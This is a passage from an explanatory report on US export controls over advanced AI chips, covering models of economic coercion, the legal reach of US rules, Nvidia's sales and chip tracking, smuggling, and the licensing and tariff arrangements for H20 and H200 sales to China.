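In the formula, Ω is the share of the country's input spending that goes to the inputs at risk, σ measures how easily producers can replace one input with another, and β measures how much output grows when producers use more of every input. The loss is the fall in the logarithm of output. If β is 0.8, the value in the paper's estimates, and a tenth of input spending is at risk, output falls by about 8% when σ is 2 but only about 2% when σ is 5. The formula applies when σ is above 1. At 1 or below, losing a single input stops production.

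Price matters here, as it did in the example. When inputs can replace one another, buyers spend a smaller share of their money on an input when its price rises, so Ω falls and the threat weakens. A government that wants leverage may therefore prefer its firms to sell cheaply, while Nvidia's shareholders would presumably prefer high prices. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), the hegemon may even subsidise its producers to keep their prices low and foreigners dependent on them.

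Leverage also rises steeply as a hegemon approaches full control of an input. Clayton and colleagues point out that controlling 95% of a supply is very different from controlling 85%, because the extra 10% may be enough to meet a medium-sized country's needs. Because of the logarithm in the formula, going from 85% to 95% adds more than twice as much to the loss as going from 75% to 85%. A buyer's state could therefore do much to weaken a threat by finding even a modest second source alongside Nvidia or TSMC, provided that its chips are good enough.

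Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power relies on financial services and that almost all of China's comes from manufacturing. They calculate that, based on trade in goods in 2019, the United States could do far more damage to Canada and Mexico than to China. But these estimates use broad industry categories, so they are a poor guide to a product as specialised as an EUV machine.

### Taking from one's own firms and from other people's

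A government has much more power over firms in its own jurisdiction. In the supplement, Clayton and colleagues let the hegemon give orders to its own firms as long as the orders do not push a firm's value below zero. The hegemon's power over such a firm equals the full value of the firm's operations, since it could close the firm down. In the example, the seller's own government could threaten the seller with losing much more than the 15 it earns on one sale.

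The hegemon in the model never takes money from its own firms, because their profits already belong to its citizens. The levies on Nvidia's Chinese sales do not fit the model very well. They make sense if the government prefers a dollar in the Treasury to a dollar in Nvidia's accounts, or if it expects Chinese buyers to pay part of the levy through higher prices.

A hegemon that wants to influence a foreign firm can press either the firm or its government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) opens with this choice, with ASML and the Dutch government as its example. Pressing firms works well when they are small, because none of them considers how giving in will weaken the rest. Pressing the government lets the hegemon threaten one industry to change what another does. ASML is not a small firm among many, so the argument seems to favour pressing the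 Dutch government, at least if the Netherlands needs other things from the United States.

Two states may also demand too much between them. If both must approve the sale in the example and each demands 12, the total of 24 exceeds the joint gain and the sale fails, although the buyer and seller could have met either demand alone. In the supplement, however, two hegemons that offer a target the same arrangement undercut each other until the target pays nothing. Leverage over chips therefore depends on whether a second state adds another veto or another source of supply.

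### How strict should export controls be?

Governments can also choose how strict to make their controls. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, treats the strictness of American chip controls as a continuous variable, S, instead of a choice between lenient and strict. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which the United States moves first by choosing S and China then responds.

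To solve such a game, one works backwards, first finding China's best response to each level of strictness and then the level that suits the United States best given those responses. This can capture gradual effects that a ban-or-allow model would miss. For instance, a slightly stricter rule might reduce American firms' sales only slightly but be just enough to make a Chinese replacement worth developing.

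The article concludes that the United States can use its current lead in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China. It also argues that, because the controls need allies' help, the United States needs enough of an advantage over its allies to reward cooperation and punish defection. Too large an advantage, however, could trap the allies in policies that harm their own interests. The article acknowledges that governments may misjudge the security benefits of such alliances.

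A leader benefits from moving first only if it can stick to its choice. The United States has changed which Nvidia chips China may buy, so Chinese officials have reason to treat any S as temporary. Clayton and colleagues instead have other countries subsidise domestic alternatives or restrict the hegemon's products before the hegemon makes its threats. That order gives the buyer's state a chance to raise the 30 in the example to 55 first.

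### What the models leave out

These models mostly treat a state as a single actor with one aim, which leaves little room for lobbying. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge this and sketch an extension in which firms offer a government campaign contributions that depend on the policy it chooses. In *Comment*, a response to their work, the political economist Frieden (2026) argues that domestic politics should be central. He notes that a product the target badly needs may also be especially profitable for the exporter, so strategic and commercial pressures can conflict.

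They clash in the chip example. Refusing the licence costs the buyer 5 and the seller 15, so the seller has three times as much reason to fight the threat as the buyer has to give in. If the seller charges 30, it bears the whole loss. Frieden points out that a threat is credible only if the government can withstand pressure from the people at home who would pay for it. A buyer that doubts the government can do so may wait for the seller to lobby against the threat.

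Secrecy causes a different problem, because the licensing state may not know that the buyer's alternative is worth 30. If it guesses 20, it will think the buyer gains 15 from the sale and may demand a concession that costs 12. The buyer actually gains only 5, so it will refuse, and a sale worth 20 will be lost when a smaller demand would have succeeded. Clayton and colleagues use this kind of uncertainty to explain why governments sometimes have to carry out their threats. They also allow for evasion. If the buyer has an even chance of getting the chip through smugglers, a blocked sale costs it only 2.5 on average.

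The seller usually knows more about these numbers than its government does, and has a reason to use that knowledge selectively. A chip company that wants a licence can emphasise how good the foreign alternatives are, since controls look pointless if the buyer can easily do without the chip. The Biden administration's 2021 request for chip companies' data might have narrowed this gap in knowledge, but officials would still have needed the expertise to interpret it.

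Governments are also divided about what they want. Frieden argues that different groups in a country define national security differently, and that outsiders cannot simply infer a government's goals from its behaviour, which may be strategic. A threat has to affect the people who can grant the concession. If the target's army is blocking the concession, threatening the army's supplies may work better than threatening the whole economy. A Chinese cloud company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips loses money, but the domestic chipmaker that gets its orders gains, and so do the officials who already wanted to stop importing chips.

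## How does a government gain legal control over a chip firm's sales?

In the example of the chip that costs 10 to make, the licensing state could demand payment only because nobody could lawfully sell the chip without its permission. A government gains that power by finding a legal connection to the sale. The chip may leave from its territory, depend on its companies' technology, or be handled by its citizens. Since 2022, the United States has used such connections to claim authority over almost every advanced AI chip in the world, but it has had much more trouble finding out where the chips go.

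### One chip, several governments

Suppose Nvidia designs an accelerator in California and TSMC makes it in Taiwan using a machine from the Dutch company ASML. Another Taiwanese company builds it into a server, which a cloud company in Malaysia wants to buy. Neither the chip nor the server has to enter the United States.

Taiwan has the most traditional claim, because governments have long controlled the goods that leave their territory. Its Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export strategic high-tech goods, so officials could stop the server at the port. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export a lithography machine, but that decision gives it no authority over the chips TSMC later prints with it. If the Dutch government objected to a sale of chips, it could only threaten to withhold further machines, parts and repairs.

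The United States relies on its foreign direct product rule, which it used in 2020 to stop foreign foundries from making Huawei's chips. The rule covers a foreign-made item that meets two conditions. The item must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is, and it must be going to a place or customer that the rule names. Nvidia's chip easily meets the first condition, since engineers laid it out with American software and TSMC makes it with American tools. The second condition no longer narrows the rule much, because the version for advanced computing chips applies to destinations worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

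American export controls can apply even to Chinese chips. In May 2025, the US government warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating those controls, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Officials reasoned that Huawei had probably obtained the chips with the help of American technology and without the necessary licence.

| State | Connection to the chip | What it can do |
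|---|---|---|
| United States | American technology, software and factory equipment | Require a licence for a sale or resale anywhere |
| Taiwan | The chip leaves a Taiwanese factory | Refuse an export permit |
| Netherlands | ASML built the lithography machine | Withhold later machines, parts and repairs |
| Malaysia | The server enters the country and stays there | Forbid the import, or require a permit before the server leaves again |
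| China | A Chinese company may be the final customer | Forbid its companies to buy or use the chip |

A legal claim matters only if the state can enforce it. People who wilfully break American export law face up to 20 years in prison, but the United States cannot easily arrest a manager in Taiwan. It can instead threaten to cut off the supply of American tools to the manager's factory, as it did over Huawei. A short-lived trading company has much less to lose, so smugglers have good reason to use one.

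### Licences, lists and end uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. It publishes a list of controlled products, sets the technical limits that determine which chips are on it, and specifies the countries to which exports of each product need a licence. The seller applies for the licence, and BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, before deciding.

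Whether a seller gets the licence it needs depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse, and the applicant has to show why its sale deserves an exception. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the buyer, the use and the risk without assuming an answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China, which opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200. The government made this change without a vote in Congress and could reverse it the same way.

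Controls on a product and a country can miss a dangerous buyer in a friendly country. The Entity List addresses this by restricting sales to named buyers, as it did with Huawei. A buyer can be listed without having broken American law. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS said in its May 2025 announcements that it might list foreign companies that trained AI models for Chinese customers if the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, "even where no export violation occurs". A foreign cloud company therefore has to consider what American officials might object to, as well as what they have prohibited.

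A company on the Entity List can try to avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Within weeks, during a truce in the trade dispute with China, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the extension. The US government had treated the extension as something it could bargain with, although the legal case for it had not changed.

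End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the product. For example, a seller may need a licence for an otherwise unrestricted item if it knows the item will go into a Chinese supercomputer. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if the seller deliberately avoided the facts. The government still has to show what the seller knew or avoided knowing.

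American law can restrict people as well as goods. Since October 2022, US citizens and residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if their work involves no American products. An American engineer doing this work for a Chinese chipmaker without a licence had to stop or risk prosecution.

### How American control spread

The controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking in China. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that stayed just within the technical limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then tightened the rules. From November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese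 company could no longer avoid the controls by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary.

In December 2024, the United States extended its export controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a guide by the law firm Covington, lists eight new product categories and eight revised ones.

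The Biden administration went furthest in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. It gave 18 close partners fairly free access, kept the near-ban on China and other arms-embargoed countries, and set quotas for most of the rest. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

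On 13 May, two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would eventually replace it. American companies and allied governments had protested against the rule. But BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies abroad into its new worldwide section, at least for the most powerful chips, so exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too.

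A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the licence requirement still applied to these companies everywhere outside the United States. Officials reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not remove it. They did not tell legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had, but reserved the right to do so later.

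The confusion caused some trouble for the government, since an unsure seller might have shipped chips that officials wanted to keep from Chinese companies. It also put the exporter at legal risk, because the exporter had to guess how officials would later interpret their own announcement. An unclear rule may therefore leave a company dependent on the state, because the company needs the goodwill of whoever enforces the rule.

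### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips that it could not buy. BIS had decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Malaysian data centre could therefore own the chips and sell only computing time to a customer in Shanghai, without any controlled item crossing China's border.

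BIS published a new rule on 19 November 2026 that largely closed this gap for big customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, a sign of a political struggle over chip policy. The rule does not redefine renting as an export. It instead controls the chips that the data centre needs in order to rent out computing power. Its main parts are:

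| Part of the rule | When a supplier needs a licence or must do more checks | Main exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | It knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million units of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Recommendation systems for online shops and social media |
| Five added countries | It ships advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, subject to reporting |
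| Foundry checks | It makes or packages an advanced chip for a designer that is neither "approved" nor "authorized" | Some other ways to show that the chip is not for AI, depending on where the designer or its parent is |

The rule measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data centre would reach the limit with about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the more powerful B200s. Leading AI developers train models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the limit covers any large training run, while small customers can stay below it.

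An operator cannot get around the limit just by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work over a network. A Chinese developer could still try to rent a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated companies. That would work for many smaller jobs but poorly for training one large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly.

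The licence requirement also continues after the first sale. If a data centre buys chips for Malaysian customers and later decides to rent them to a Chinese company above the limit, the change of use needs a licence. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign servers, even though export law often exempts foreign goods that contain only a little American content.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have 30 days to arrive. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule came into force. Companies may persuade BIS to revise the rule, but they have to obey it in the meantime. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government the authority to act before hearing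 objections, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

BIS justified requiring licences for the five added countries by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Because American buyers are exempt, Microsoft or Amazon can supply a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, whereas a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. The rule may therefore shift business towards American cloud companies, intentionally or not. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and new licence requirements.

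The foundry checks address a different way around the controls, in which a Chinese designer hides its connection to a restricted company and orders AI chips from TSMC as though they were for something else. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying one Chinese designer after a TSMC-made chip turned up in a Huawei processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the foundry has acceptable evidence to the contrary. The November rule allows fewer kinds of evidence from designers without approval.

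The same rule finally deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The Trump administration therefore abandoned Biden's quotas for most countries while keeping the legal claim that had made them possible.

### Customer checks and chip locations

Export controls also have a panopticon effect, because companies that apply for a licence have to tell the government about their customers. Officials can use this information to identify other buyers, although it is far from complete.

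The January 2026 policy on chips for China shows how much officials can ask for. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the applicant to list remote users of the chips who are in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. The organisation that receives the chips must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Officials could learn from one application which Chinese companies want computing power and where they plan to get it.

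The November rule extends these checks to many sales that do not go to China. Johnson quotes its requirement that data centres, foreign foundries and exporters investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by people in the restricted countries. Suppliers must also report monthly when they use the exclusion for American buyers in the five added countries. BIS can compare those reports with licence applications and shipping records, and may notice a data centre that buys more chips than its known customers need.

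A report records where a chip was supposed to go, so the government also wants to know where it is now. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

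EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from server data and message travel times. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and receives a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slower reply proves less, because a busy network can also delay messages from nearby chips.

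The software covers more than 100,000 of the millions of chips that Nvidia has sold for data centres. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement and did not make clear whether older equipment would need the software. It also cautions against thinking of Fleet Intelligence as a built-in GPS tracker or remote off switch. Nvidia plans to keep inspecting some customers' sites in person, which would help with servers that stop sending data.

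A smuggler has no reason to install the software or keep it running. But if Nvidia knows which chips it sold to a data centre, a lack of signals from those chips may be suspicious enough to justify an inspection. The method works best against a registered cloud company that wants to buy from Nvidia again, and poorly once somebody has moved the chips to an unknown owner who already has everything they need.

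Nvidia also sees the data before the government does. BIS can demand records and punish false statements, but Nvidia designs the software, chooses much of what it collects and understands the results better than most officials. Chips have no central archive like SWIFT's. The records are spread among Nvidia, server makers, distributors and cloud companies in many countries, and some of those companies may be lying.

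### What sellers know about their customers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

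Huang attributed the difficulty to the way Nvidia sells its chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia supplies computer manufacturers, which combine its chips with other companies' parts and sell the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers. A cloud provider may then rent them to a customer that Nvidia has never dealt with. This description is accurate, but Huang had a reason to emphasise it, because a company can use ignorance as a defence if the law depends on what it knew.

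Two days earlier, House investigators had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. These answers show how little the investigators could learn by asking one person. They are weak evidence that he was hiding anything, because the head of a company that sells millions of chips could not be expected to remember every order.

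Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China, bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because on paper it was Singaporean. Chris McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. In this case, neither the state's licence rules nor Nvidia's ability to refuse direct sales was enough to stop the supply.

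McGuire also describes a gap in the law. American controls generally do not require a licence to sell AI chips to a Chinese company's affiliate inside the United States, because a domestic sale is not an export. Companies can therefore sell them without a licence to Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres would need a licence to send the chips on to a prohibited customer, but at that point the government is relying on Aivres to apply for one.

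Estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling may have changed considerably since then. Criminal cases give a firmer but much lower figure because they include only what investigators find. In December 2025, US prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's chips. At $40,000 a chip, including part of the cost of the server, that would be about 4,000 chips.

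Megaspeed's purchases might change the estimate considerably. Johnson cites reports that its deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion, enough to buy about 300,000 chips at the same price. But some of those chips may have stayed in Southeast Asia, and senators could not get Huang to say how many Megaspeed had received. McGuire thinks investigators should trace the chips to individual data centres with the help of Nvidia and all its customers. Investigators can subpoena American companies for the records, but they may also need a foreign government to let them into the building if a server changed hands in Singapore or Malaysia.

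## Who decided whether Nvidia could sell to China?

While smugglers moved some of its chips into China, Nvidia was trying to sell others there legally. Between 2022 and 2025, the US government stopped those sales three times and allowed them again twice. By November 2026, it had approved sales of hundreds of thousands of chips, but the Chinese government was letting in few of them and Nvidia had stopped shipping.

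### Chips built to fit the limits

The controls of October 2022 applied to a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800, on much the same scale as the TPP measure that BIS uses now, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a speed of exactly 600. Nvidia reduced the speed to 400 and sold the resulting chip in China as the A800, then made a similar change to its newer H100 to produce the H800. These chips did AI calculations as fast as the originals, so the slower connections mattered mainly to customers who joined thousands of chips to train one model.

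BIS closed this route in October 2023. It dropped the connection test and instead limited a chip's total processing power and its processing power per unit of area. Nvidia then made the H20, which scores 2,368 for total processing power, just under one of the new limits, 2,400. The H100 scores about 15,800. The limits did not cover memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. This made it good at inference, or running a finished model, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory.

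Until early 2025, Washington set the limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia decided what to build within them. Nvidia estimated in August 2022 that the first restrictions put about $400 million of one quarter's sales at risk. The 2023 limits cost it more. In November 2023 it told investors that China and the other affected countries had provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue, and in February 2024 that China's share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage. Sales of the H20 recovered some of the loss. In the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia took $17.1 billion from China and Hong Kong, 13% of its revenue, though that figure also includes gaming chips.

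### The H20 and the 15% agreement

That arrangement ended on 9 April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had promised to buy. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

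The size of the charge shows the risk of designing a product for one country. Customers elsewhere could buy faster Nvidia chips, so few wanted an H20. Nvidia sold some of the stock outside China but recovered only $180 million of what it had written off.

Officials began issuing licences for some Chinese customers in July. In August, the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds. It was not clear how Nvidia was supposed to pay. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, told investors later that month that the government "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement" (Fortune, 2025). She thought H20 sales could still reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical issues receded (Fortune, 2025).

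H20 sales came to about $50 million. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's next earnings call says large orders did not arrive because of geopolitical issues and stronger Chinese competition. "Geopolitical issues" could refer to either government, but Nvidia's customers had licences by then, so pressure from Beijing is the more likely explanation. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing was making the US licences nearly worthless just as Washington began charging for them. Washington's 15% share of $50 million would be $7.5 million.

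### Can the government charge for an export licence?

Lawyers had two main objections to the 15% agreement. The first rests on the US Constitution's rule that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but the Supreme Court requires the charge to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour tax on exports, set at only 0.125% of the cargo's value, because cargo value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses the harbour. A 15% share of sales is even less related to the cost of reviewing a licence application.

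The other objection is that the Export Control Reform Act, the law under which BIS issues licences, forbids any fee for submitting, processing or considering an application. If Nvidia had to promise the money to get the licence, the payment looks like such a fee, whatever the government calls it.

The government could reply that Nvidia agreed to pay, which would make the arrangement a contract and not a tax. This defence is weak because Nvidia would have lost the licence if it had refused. A better answer to the constitutional objection is that TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a chip shipped from there to China never enters an American state and arguably isn't exported "from any State". But the ban on licence fees still applies, because it covers BIS licences wherever the goods are shipped from.

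These arguments matter only if someone takes them to court. American courts generally require plaintiffs to have suffered a loss themselves, and Nvidia and AMD had the clearest losses. But both needed more licences from the government they would be suing. A levy of doubtful legality can therefore survive if the companies paying it depend on the government for licences.

### How a tariff replaced the levy

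In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing score, to approved Chinese customers. His decision followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. Trump also set a higher price, writing in a post quoted by ArcaMax that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America".

This time the government created a legal route for the money through two measures issued within a day of each other in January 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis's guide, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), explains both. The first, the BIS rule, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, but only for chips shipped from the United States to China or Macau. The presumption would still apply if Nvidia shipped an H200 to China directly from Taiwan.

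The second measure is a 25% tariff on imports of chips in the same performance range. Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Together, the two measures work like this:

1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings it into the United States and pays the 25% tariff.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample of the shipment.
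4. The chips leave for China under a BIS licence.

The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public agencies and several other domestic uses. It therefore falls mainly on chips imported for re-export.

On paper, this answers both objections. The government collects an import duty, which the Constitution allows, and charges nothing for the licence. The BIS rule does not mention a payment. Courts have also given presidents considerable freedom under Section 232.

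A challenger could still argue that the tariff is an export tax in substance. The exemptions support that argument, and so does Trump's announcement of the tariff, which he linked to his promise of a 25% share. It is hard to see how a chip threatens American industry by passing through a laboratory on its way to China. The government also gave up its best reply to the constitutional objection when it routed the chips through the United States, because an H200 that leaves from an American port is plainly an export from a state. Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, so the scheme raises money only if the government withholds that refund.

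A 25% tariff may bring in less than 25% of sales, because customs officials apply it to a product's value when it enters the country. If Nvidia declared a chip at $20,000 and a Chinese buyer later paid $25,000, the duty would be $5,000, or 20% of the sale.

### What Nvidia had to promise

The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000, and Nvidia's newer B200 is far too powerful. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fall just under the limits, as it had with the A800 and the H20.

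Besides the customer checks and laboratory tests, the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions on supply:

| Subject | What the exporter must show |
|---|---|
| American orders | Sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips |
| Factory capacity | Foundries will not divert capacity from similar or better chips for US users |
| Volume | China and Macau will receive at most half as much computing power from the chip as US customers have received since its launch |
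| Use | No military, intelligence or weapons user will have the chips, even by remote access |

The volume limit allows China one H200 for every two that American customers have received. That allowance was unlikely to grow much, because American customers had moved to newer chips.

The condition on factory capacity gives officials the most discretion. TSMC's advanced lines were fully booked, so almost any wafer it processed for China might have served an American customer instead. Officials could probably use this to justify refusing a licence, or they could accept Nvidia's production plans and approve it. BIS also reserved the right to disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason, which would suspend case-by-case review for the exporters using it until they found another. Nvidia would have no right to a licence even if it met every condition.

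Some members of Congress wanted to limit this discretion. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), the bill would require the administration to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, much as it does with arms sales. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee approved a chip-licensing bill from Mast by 42 votes to 2 in January. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed it and endorsed the complaint that it would restrict the president. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, so Trump could keep control of the policy even though a committee led by his own party had backed the bill almost unanimously.

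### Approved in Washington, held up by Beijing

On 19 November 2026, Mast also put pressure on the administration by using a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000.

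BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications by 11 May 2026, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of what the companies wanted. The total included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

The Defense Department had identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military, which is why Mast objected. But the department's list does not itself prohibit exports, and BIS decides for itself whether a buyer is a military user. Its officials may have had little time to decide. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. A BIS spokesperson replied to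 Mast's release by pointing to the extra security requirements in the January rule.

Approval also did not guarantee delivery. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, mark the chips "Approved, not shipped". Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reports that in July the US government was licensing more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible.

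By then Beijing was holding up the sales. Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies, but each purchase also needed permission from China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The first sizeable deliveries reached the mainland only in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The US allowed each company to buy up to 100,000. Chinese regulators wanted them to keep most of those chips outside the mainland and pointed them towards Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run so many.

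Beijing also tried to control how companies used the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, describes earlier reporting that officials would let companies buy limited numbers for training models but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. If the aim was to support domestic chipmakers, this was a sensible way to ration foreign chips, because companies would get Nvidia's chips for the work that domestic chips did worst and domestic suppliers would keep the orders they could fill adequately.

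This policy raised the companies' costs. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, around $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The worldwide memory shortage probably caused part of that increase, but buyers would hardly have paid so much if they could have ordered freely from Nvidia.

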